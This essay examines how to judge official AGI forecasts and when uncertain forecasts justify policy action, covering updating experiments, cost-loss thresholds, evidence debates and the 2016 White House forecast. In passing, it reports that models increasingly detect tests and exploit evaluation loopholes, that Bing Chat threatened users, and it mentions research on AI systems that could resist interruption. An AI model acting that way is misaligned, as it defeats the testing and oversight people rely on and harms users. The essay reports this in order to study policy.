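The type of evidence may partly explain why the economists moved too slowly and the volunteers moved too much. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested how people judge whether a situation has changed. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After every ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened.

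The participants knew the mix of colours in each bin and the chance (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) of a switch before each draw. In the noisiest version, the bins were 60% and 40% red, so a blue ball multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5. In the clearest, they were 90% and 10% red, so a blue ball multiplied the odds by 9.

Participants responded to these differences, but far too little. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the participants' answers to estimate how much weight they gave each piece of information. Converted into likelihood ratios, the estimates imply that participants treated the weakest blue balls as if they multiplied the odds by about 2.1 instead of 1.5, and the strongest by about 5.6 instead of 9. They also acted as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance about 10%.

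Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People concentrate on the signal, here the colour of the ball, and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. They therefore tend to underreact when change is common and signals are clear, and to overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy. This prediction is about the relative size of reactions across conditions, but participants in this experiment underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball raised their estimate by 12 percentage points when it should have raised it by 23. With the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, it raised their estimate by 2.2 points instead of 5.6.

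Practice helped a little at first, but the neglect persisted to the end of the session. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern of overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

Officials who follow AI regularly see weak signals, such as product demonstrations and executives' predictions, and occasionally a strong one, such as a carefully measured trend that has held for years. If they behave like the participants, the same department could overreact to a demonstration and underreact to the trend. Their task is also harder than the participants' was, because nobody tells them how often a technology changes course or how many impressive demonstrations come to nothing.

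Massey and Wu give business examples of updating too much and too little. In the late 1980s Xerox put significant resources into making chips with X-rays because Japanese manufacturers were doing so, but the industry never made the switch. A decade earlier Schwinn, then the leading American bicycle maker, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and it later went bankrupt. Massey and Wu advise caution about both stories, and they are right to, since people know the stories only because of how they ended.

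### Alarm that people could have predicted

Some people become much more worried about AI whenever a better model appears, even though they expected one. Joe Carlsmith noticed this in himself while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as he describes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He writes about the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any forecast.

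In his example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, the person will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. The person's estimate today should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Many people would give a much lower number, because a model that doesn't exist yet doesn't frighten them. When it arrives on schedule, they jump to 50%, although they have learned little they didn't expect.

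Carlsmith infers from this that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 5% had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, their average future estimate would be at least 6%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. An adviser who gives a 1% chance of something should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never raise it to 10%. By the same rule, a ministry with sound forecasts that started at 5% had at most a one-in-seven chance of ever reaching 35%. Such an unlikely rise is a reason to question the 5%, but it is far from proof that the 5% was wrong.

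He found the fault in his own 2021 estimates, which put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied that once such systems existed, he would think catastrophe only about 8% likely. He realised he expected to be more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

One objection is that fear at close range may be a worse guide than calm judgement from a distance. Carlsmith accepts that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash merely because they know they will panic on board. On AI, he mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. Officials who attend a demonstration have the same problem. Their surprise is useful evidence if the system does something that seemed unlikely from the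 file. If it does what they would have expected from the file, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however impressive the demonstration was.

Rising worry can also be reasonable. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, another AI researcher, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will tell them so. They have an 80% chance of passing that spot without seeing a sign, and their estimated risk of death should then rise, but only to 10%. An official who thinks that advanced AI is likely and will probably be harmless could similarly expect a few years of slowly growing concern, though not a sudden leap.

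One reader replied that someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year until 2050, and none after that, will become a little less worried every year unless it happens. Another addressed the opposite pattern, swinging back and forth between more and less worry. A sound forecaster at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making ten such round trips is below half a percent, so someone who expects to keep swinging is doing something wrong.

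A third reader defended predictable revision itself, citing economists' work on financial markets, whose interest-rate forecasts seem to keep moving in the same direction. The reader argued that rational forecasters can revise this way when the thing they are forecasting drifts slowly. This is a good reply to a critic who looks back over a single run of rises, because forecasters who couldn't know how long the drift would last may have made a sound forecast at every step. It is a weaker defense of the person in the GPT-6 example, who did expect the advance.

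The same trend can support opposite conclusions. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people reasoned that a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have to stop, and a slump would follow unless AGI came first. The doubling time was probably nearer six to ten months, which left much more room for growth. People who accept the same trend but disagree about what limits it will assign it different likelihood ratios, and a fair range has to include both ratios if both were reasonable at the time.

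Carlsmith also warns against protecting an old estimate. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should say 10% and admit the mistake. A sudden large revision can therefore be the right response, because it corrects a prior that was wrong from the start. A judge who punishes it as overreaction gives other officials a reason to revise their forecasts in small steps that look respectable.

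### What a single official record can reveal

The record of official AGI forecasts is very short. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their test only when the total movement is at least 3. The ministry's path has a movement of 0.035, so it would take about 86 such paths to reach that threshold. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of people who exaggerated every signal by a fixed amount, the test detected the exaggeration in only 10% of trials that used ten complete series of forecasts, and even with 100 series it did so in only 62%.

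Too little movement is even harder to prove from one series of estimates. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has a 50% chance of getting through the last ten days without one, a sound observer raises his estimated chance of winning by a few points after each day without a gaffe, until it reaches 100%. Ten small rises in a row look like extreme slowness, yet each one is correct. Large falls balance them in the campaigns where he does make a gaffe. An official who raises an estimate slightly each year because AI progress hasn't stalled may also be updating correctly.

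Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposes pooling forecasts of different events when there are too few forecasts of each one. A judge could combine a government's forecasts about translation, driverless cars and AI in medicine with its forecasts about AGI. That would help, but less than the number of forecasts suggests, because one breakthrough can change all of them.

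The tests also need numbers, which officials rarely give. If "unlikely" means anything from 10% to 30% and "plausible" anything from 20% to 50%, a move from the first word to the second could be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 40-point rise. The judge shouldn't pick a convenient figure and then fault the official for being inconsistent with it. The risk of misjudging an update this way is greatest for tiny probabilities. Carlsmith imagines pressing someone for the chance that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, then corrects it to one in 10^40. This raises the estimate ten-billion-fold, though the person has learned nothing.

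Revisions are unpredictable only if every forecast in the series concerns the same event. Suppose an official has always given AGI by 2035 a 10% chance under a demanding definition and a 40% chance under a loose one. If the official switches from the demanding definition to the loose one, the published figure rises by 30 percentage points without any new evidence.

A moving deadline has a similar effect. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year will always give it a 40% chance of arriving within the next ten. If it hasn't arrived after five years, their estimate for the original deadline will have fallen to 23%. An official who says "at least ten years away" in 2020 and repeats it in 2025 has moved the earliest arrival date from 2030 to 2035.

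## When does an uncertain forecast justify acting?

An official who has settled on a probability still has to decide what to do about it. Ben Buchanan, the Biden adviser whom Klein questioned, thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade, and Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* discusses what taking that prospect seriously would mean. The answer depends partly on the cost of acting, since a 10% chance of harm can be enough to justify a cheap measure but far too low to justify an expensive one.

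### The action threshold

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not some harm arrives, and averts a loss of L if it does. If the harm has probability p, the measure averts p × L on average. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, and dividing both sides by L gives the action threshold:

act when p > C / L

The 10% threshold in the flood experiment came from this rule.

Meteorologists call C/L the cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the idea to work from 1952 and 1977. If the chance of rain is 10%, people whose ratio is below 10% should take precautions and the rest shouldn't, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), forecasting the true probability minimizes avoidable costs at every ratio. An official who inflates a 10% risk to 30% to get attention therefore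 doesn't help people whose threshold is 5%, who would have acted anyway, and misleads everyone whose threshold is between 10% and 30%.

Most measures avert only part of a loss. If a harm would cause a loss of 50 and a measure costing 1 would halve it, the measure averts 25, so the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/25, or 4%. An official who thinks the harm is 10% likely doesn't expect it but should still take the measure, because it averts a loss of 2.5 on average. At 2% it averts only 0.5, which is less than it costs.

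American lawyers know the same rule as the Hand formula. In January 1944 workers in New York harbour retied the lines of a barge, the Anna C, which then broke loose, crashed and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant was not aboard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947), the judge who had held the tug owners responsible in the T.J. Hooper case, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Casebriefs' summary of the case for law students says an owner must take a precaution when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability that the barge breaks away and L the damage it would do. Dividing by L gives P > B/L, the meteorologists' rule. Courts usually apply it after an accident, though, when hindsight tends to inflate their estimate of P.

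The invented ministry's spending choices were clear because both thresholds lay outside its range of probabilities. When a threshold lies inside the range, careful officials could decide either way, and a critic can't fairly call either choice late or excessive. In 2016, the White House said that policy should be the same whichever forecast was right. Officials can say this only if no available measure has a threshold between the forecasts.

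### Measures that might not work

The 4% threshold applies if the measure is certain to halve the loss. If it has only an even chance of working, it averts 12.5 on average and the threshold doubles to 8%. A measure can also make things worse, for example if companies relax their own checks because a regulator has certified a system. If a measure has a 60% chance of averting 25 and a 40% chance of adding 5, it reduces the loss by 13 on average, and the threshold is about 7.7%.

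Very large losses push the threshold towards zero. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss, which would make any precaution worthwhile at any probability. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, reply in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the benefits may be just as unlimited, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinities on both sides, the formula gives no answer. Officials can avoid this by using a large but finite loss and estimating how much a particular measure would lower its probability, which is often very little. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the risk if authoritarian states carried on.

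### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often act later. Waiting is more valuable when a measure is hard to undo and better evidence is on the way.

Suppose a binding limit on the most capable AI models costs 10, which the government can't recover if the limit turns out to be unnecessary, and averts losses of 40 if dangerous systems arrive. By a simple comparison of costs and expected benefits, the limit is worth imposing if the probability of dangerous systems is above 25%. At 30%, imposing it now averts losses of 12 on average, a net gain of 2.

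For a cost of 1, the government could instead set up a testing body that reports in a year. If dangerous systems are coming, the tests have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. If they aren't, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm. The government would then impose the limit only after an alarm. At 30%, the chance of a correct alarm is 24% and the chance of a false one is 14%, so the net gain is:

0.24 × 40 − 0.38 × 10 − 1 = 4.8

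This beats 2 because the government usually avoids paying for a limit it doesn't need. The same sum at other probabilities gives these results:

| Probability of dangerous systems | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 11.5% | Do neither |
| 11.5% to 50% | Build the testing body and wait for its result |
| Above 50% | Impose the limit now |

The option to wait raises the threshold for an immediate limit from 25% to 50%. A government that puts the probability at 30% isn't late if it declines to impose the limit, but it is late if it also fails to build the testing body.

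The case for waiting would be weaker if harm occurred during the delay or if testing were poor. If a limit imposed a year later averted only 30 instead of 40, the threshold for acting immediately would fall to 32%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If the tests caught dangerous systems only half the time, the threshold for an immediate limit would be about 30%.

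The example also assumes that the government can build a testing body within the year. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes years to hire scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design lawful powers. They also argue that governments which start only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss the chance to respond proportionately. If so, a government can already be late in preparing years before it needs the final measure. It can often prepare without committing to that measure. American officials, for example, could have made the swine flu vaccine without yet deciding to inject it.

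### Six measures, from cheap to costly

Governments have several ways to prepare for advanced AI. The table ranks them roughly by cost and by how hard they are to undo.

| Measure | Main cost | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring trends, surveys and test results | A few salaries | At once |
| In-house expertise | Pay high enough to attract specialists | Easily, but rebuilding it takes years |
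| Reporting duties for developers | Paperwork, and the risk of leaking secrets | By repealing a rule |
| Public testing bodies | Staff, computers and secure access to models | Easily, but rebuilding them takes years |
| Rules triggered by stated capabilities | Little until the trigger, then the full cost of the rule | Easily before the trigger, harder afterwards |
| Binding limits on development or sale | Lost products and research, and enforcement | With difficulty, since lost time doesn't come back |

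The ranking is approximate because different people bear the costs. Taxpayers fund a testing body, while developers bear most of the cost of reporting, and that cost may matter more to a small company than to a large one.

Some reporting duties are very light. Winter and Bullock write that a rule the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That understates the work, because the companies would first have had to compile the safety test results and security measures to report. But none of them objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it, so this measure was at least easy to reverse.

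Expertise is harder to buy because private employers can pay AI specialists many times a government salary. The UK gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They argue that a programme with only a 5% chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution is still worth its cost. By the formula, a programme that costs 100 million and has a 5% chance of helping must bring benefits of more than 2 billion if it helps. That seems plausible for some programmes, but the argument would justify almost any of them, so a ministry can't use it to choose between them.

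People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on rules that take effect when a model reaches a stated capability. Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2028 and someone who expects them in 2050 can both support a rule that applies once a model passes a particular test. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models improved, though most such commitments are voluntary.

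A trigger can quickly go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underneath it. Winter and Bullock conclude that agencies should define such triggers, since they can revise them faster than legislators can. A crude trigger does less damage if it leads only to registration, because a company that registers unnecessarily faces at worst some extra paperwork. If it leads to a binding limit, it could stop a harmless product or miss a dangerous one.

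### The dispute about evidence

Governments have been arguing about how much evidence they need before choosing among these measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prepared by an international panel of experts, named this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench ineffective measures, which is a stronger objection because a government can stop an unnecessary measure more easily than an entrenched one. Officials need an estimate of the size of each danger to decide what to do, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no specific policy recommendations.

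Newsom justified his veto of SB 1047 by calling for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, argued in a 2024 article that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that demanding such evidence can prevent it from appearing. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it.

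They also argue that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and the earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. In the formula, a run of safe launches should lower p, but a prediction based on how the machine works can still justify a high p.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. As of February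 2025, they credited the UK and Canada with only one each, a government AI institute, and the EU with nine in full and five in part.

Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They compare recent calls for more evidence on AI with a 1965 statement against acting on smoking, and the wording is very similar. But by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the critics of SB 1047 were disputing harms that hadn't yet happened. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 academics had company ties that their article did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. The formula also supports requiring a higher probability before imposing a more burdensome measure.

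In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. They recommend transparency, independent testing and systems for reporting harmful incidents. They also advise officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. L in the formula should therefore include only the added harm.

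Some sceptics reject this arithmetic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. They are right that nobody can check such an estimate the way one checks a weather forecast. But an official who rejects the measure costing 1 in the earlier example is still acting as if the probability were below 4%, or as if the measure were costlier or less effective than it seemed. Working out the threshold at least makes those assumptions explicit.

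Bommasani's 2024 group and Casper's disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want stronger evidence for more burdensome rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among researchers from many countries, also recommends that governments set up reporting that generates evidence. It is still an open question how burdensome the supposedly light measures are.

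### The case against acting early

An early rule may be wrong and still last for decades. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Amending a law is slow, and only 27 bills became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock think America's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight than the act does.

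Bommasani and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the internet. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and the security weaknesses remained after millions of strangers joined. In 1988 a student's program meant to count connected machines spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Both accounts could be right, because the internet may have benefited from light regulation of businesses and suffered from weak security standards. Neither account shows what an earlier rule would have done, and the writers on both sides chose their examples knowing how they ended.

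Early rules can also prevent benefits, which are easy to leave out of C because nobody sees them. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors too expensive and kept countries burning fossil fuels, and Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution. That estimate depends on how much of the cost of reactors was due to regulation, but lost benefits belong in C whether or not it is right. If the measure that cost 1 and averted 25 also had a 10% chance of blocking technology worth 30, its expected cost would be 4 and its threshold would rise from 4% to 16%.

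Large companies may benefit from rules that burden everyone. A compliance cost of €2 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning €20 billion, but 40% for a start-up earning €5 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against requirements that favour established companies in this way. Some leading AI companies have asked for mandatory audits, perhaps because audits are cheap and useful, or because they expect smaller competitors to struggle with them.

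Companies can also weaken the rules. American tobacco firms lobbied successfully for a one-line warning on cigarette packets, and federal regulation then overrode stronger action by the states. An early measure can therefore be worse than none if it prevents a better one.

Another objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede this. They believe the Trump administration, in a contract dispute with Anthropic, misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, so they leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals and favour testing, information and expertise. Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry about reporting duties by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This is too optimistic, since governments also tighten rules after scandals and to please voters.

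Together, these objections greatly raise the thresholds for binding limits and detailed laws. They apply much less to monitoring and expertise, which don't stop anyone from building anything. The thresholds for reporting and testing fall in between and depend on how narrowly officials design the requirements.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prevent the harm it predicted by prompting people to act. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, explain that early research on the ozone layer and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, partly to prompt action before it was too late. Scientists then measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible. Few people now call the ozone warnings excessive, because the damage became visible before the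 warnings succeeded. If governments had acted a decade earlier, there might have been little damage to see, and the warnings might have looked excessive.

Officials usually warn about what will happen if nobody acts, so a critic can't test a warning by looking only at what happened after people acted. Suppose officials warn of a 40% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack, and the government then takes measures that cut the risk to 10%. There is now a 90% chance that no attack follows and the warning looks like a false alarm.

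The absence of an attack counts slightly against the warning. A critic might think the original risk was equally likely to be 40% or 2%. With the measures in place, the chance of no attack is 90% if the original risk was 40% and 99.5% if it was 2%. When no attack comes, the critic's confidence in the 2% estimate should rise from 50% to about 52.5%. If the government had done nothing, the same result would have raised that confidence to 62%, because the chance of an attack under the higher estimate would have been 40% instead of 10%.

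The same reasoning can protect a useless measure, since its supporters can always say it worked. Critics can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the attack happening, such as attempts the measures blocked, or attacks in similar countries that took no precautions. Officials can make this easier by writing down beforehand what they expect to see if the danger is real and the measures work. A government that expects its testing body to find dangerous abilities in several models a year, and finds none for five years, has a reason to lower its estimate of the danger or check whether the tests work.

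## Was the 2016 White House forecast of "at least decades" reasonable?

In October 2016 the Obama White House published the first clear official forecast of general AI, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. By general AI the council meant AGI in the usual sense, a system that can handle the full range of cognitive tasks. It wrote that such a system "will not be achieved for at least decades". It described this as the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with them.

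The council was more cautious elsewhere in the document. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called general AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, that is, before late 2036. A later chapter cited a survey in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

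The council also warned, citing a review, that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. But "at least decades" is itself such a forecast, so the warning should have made the council less confident about a late arrival as well as an early one.

### Progress on particular tasks

An evidence file for 12 October 2016, the date of the cover letter, would include remarkable results in image recognition and Go. On a well-known image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

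AlphaGo's win mattered because people had said in advance what it would mean. In 1997 a *New York Times* article claimed that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Anyone who still believed that in 2016 should have sharply raised their estimate of how advanced AI was. Most AI researchers didn't, because they knew that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a massive search through possible moves and could only play Go.

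That was a good reason for a small update, but it's easy to misuse. Researchers can explain almost any success after the fact as a narrow trick, and a forecaster who always accepts that explanation will never update. The council recognized part of this problem when it noted that people often stop thinking of a task as AI once a computer can do it.

### What experts expected

The council cited *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

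The sample leaned towards believers in AGI. The largest group, with 72 replies, had attended conferences on AGI. Only 29 replies came from the 100 most-cited AI authors, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

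Other surveys gave very different results, partly because they asked about different events.

| Year asked | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | People at a conference for AI's 50th anniversary | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | About 19% said within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2050 |
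| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents | Machines can do most professions | 50% chance by 2040 |
| 2016 | Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Superintelligence, far beyond human ability | 7.5% said within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, ran the 2016 poll to test whether leading experts shared the views Müller and Bostrom had found. He asked about a harder target than general AI, so the gap between the two surveys is smaller than it looks.

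*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. The researchers answered in 2016, but the results came out in May 2017, so they're more useful as a check on the older surveys than as evidence the White House could have used.

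### Failed predictions

The council gave past optimism as a reason for doubt. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, but it took 40 years. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

Considering only the famous failures would be misleading, though. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people in the field, and most expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). By 2016, neither they nor the pessimists at the 2006 conference had been proved wrong. The record therefore justified discounting confident predictions of imminent success, but it didn't show that experts as a whole had always been too hopeful.

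### Dissent at the time

The White House asked the public for comments in June 2016 and received 161. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects excerpts from some of them. MIRI studies the dangers of advanced AI and had reason to highlight an early date for its arrival, but none of the excerpts gives one. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote of "high levels of uncertainty" among experts. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI described the problem of giving AI systems human values as one for "the very long term".

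Scientific societies were more dismissive. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that most experts thought it was decades away and that it might never arrive.

The sharpest criticism came six weeks after publication. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that officials should have compared AI to the evolution of the human brain, not to mobile computing. The council had written only that "many" people made the mobile comparison. Hibbard had been calling for public control of AI since 2002, and he foresaw that people would soon talk to machines as constant companions. However, he gave no date for human-level AI, so his essay challenges the council's view of AI's importance more than its forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

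Hibbard also suspected that officials privately expected more than they wrote and wanted to avoid alarming people. He offered no evidence for this.

### The Pentagon's scientific advisers

In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, published a second official assessment, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Pentagon had asked them whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would require. They were briefed in June and July 2016, so they judged nearly the same evidence as the council.

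JASON described deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, as a revolution, but saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and spend more on AI that helps people do their jobs.

JASON was impressed by deep learning but still saw no path to AGI, so its view is better evidence than that of a group that dismissed both. JASON's summary claimed that policy, more than technology, was now holding back self-driving cars, although a later chapter described them as only just acceptable in easy conditions.

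The JASON report was also less certain than its summary suggests. It noted that no existing system could look at one of its illustrations, a street scene, and discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in an accordion player's tip bag. But it conceded that deep learning might manage this with enough data on human behaviour, and that there was no "bright line" between such abilities and general intelligence.

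JASON's agreement with the council is weaker support than an independent judgment would be. Both cited the same Stanford panel of AI researchers, and AAAI's president briefed JASON while AAAI was advising the White House.

### From "at least decades" to a probability

Testing the forecast requires enough evidence to estimate a range for the probability that general AI, as the council defined it, would arrive by late 2036.

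Müller and Bostrom's survey gives the highest figures. Its respondents put the chance at 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040, and a straight line between those points passes through about 41% in 2036. For the most-cited authors, who said 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050, the figure is about 28%. Grace and colleagues' estimate of 50% within 45 years implies about 27% within 20, if the chance is the same every year. The first two figures should come down somewhat, because Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than matching people at every cognitive task.

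A calculation that ignores experts altogether gives lower figures. By 2016 researchers had been working on AI for 60 years without building general AI. An old rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, can be written as:

chance of success in the next 20 years = 20 / (60 + 20 + b)

Here b depends on how likely success seemed in the first year, before anyone had tried. A chance of 1 in 2 makes b 1 and the answer 25%, a chance of 1 in 100 makes b 99 and the answer 11%, and a chance of 1 in 300 makes b 299 and the answer 5%. The rule probably gives too low an answer, because it counts a year of research in 1960 the same as one in 2016, when many more people were working with far better computers.

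A careful person could therefore have defended anything from about 5% to 30%. The verdict on the council depends on what its words meant.

| Reading of the forecast | Chance of general AI by late 2036 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It can't happen by then | 0% | Late |
| It is very unlikely by then, as the cover letter says | 5% to 20% | Within the range |
| It probably won't happen by then | Anything below 50% | Too vague to fault |

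The 5% to 20% range comes from the scale that American intelligence agencies use for the phrase "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith didn't say they were using it, but it's a fair guide to how officials in Washington would have understood them.

The 0% figure is the most literal reading of the main text, but it conflicts with the council's own footnote, since 2030 was only 14 years away. The cover letter is a better guide to what officials thought, and the forecast it describes was reasonable. But the sentence most people quote was more confident than the evidence justified.

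Some readers will have taken "decades" to mean at least 30 years. The same methods give a range of about 8% to 44% for general AI by 2046, so only someone near the sceptical end of that range could have defended calling it very unlikely.

### Should the forecast have affected policy?

The council concluded that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy" because the right near- and medium-term measures were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. That reasoning holds only if no available measure had an action threshold between 5% and 30%.

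It was probably true for regulation. Even Soares advised the government against broad regulatory interventions, and MIRI called the council's recommendations on AGI reasonable. The people who worried most about superintelligence mainly wanted research. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, for example, proposed four research topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system that would gain from resisting.

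How much to spend on that research, however, depends partly on how likely general AI is to arrive soon. The federal government put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI research in 2015. If a $50 million programme on long-term safety would avert losses of $500 million should general AI arrive by 2036, it would be worth funding only if the probability of arrival by then were above 10%. Someone who thought the probability was 5% would refuse to fund it, and someone who thought it was 30% would fund it. The council recommended investing in research on long-term capabilities and how to manage them, but it named no sum.

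### How the council reached its forecast

The council looked for evidence fairly widely. Its staff held five public workshops and published all the comments five weeks before the report came out. They heard from people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the idea absurd. They described the fear accurately, including the possibility of human extinction, and responded to it.

The White House report handled the expert survey badly. It quoted the date by which half the respondents saw even odds of human-level AI, but left out that half also saw at least a 10% chance by 2022, which is the kind of early date that planners need.

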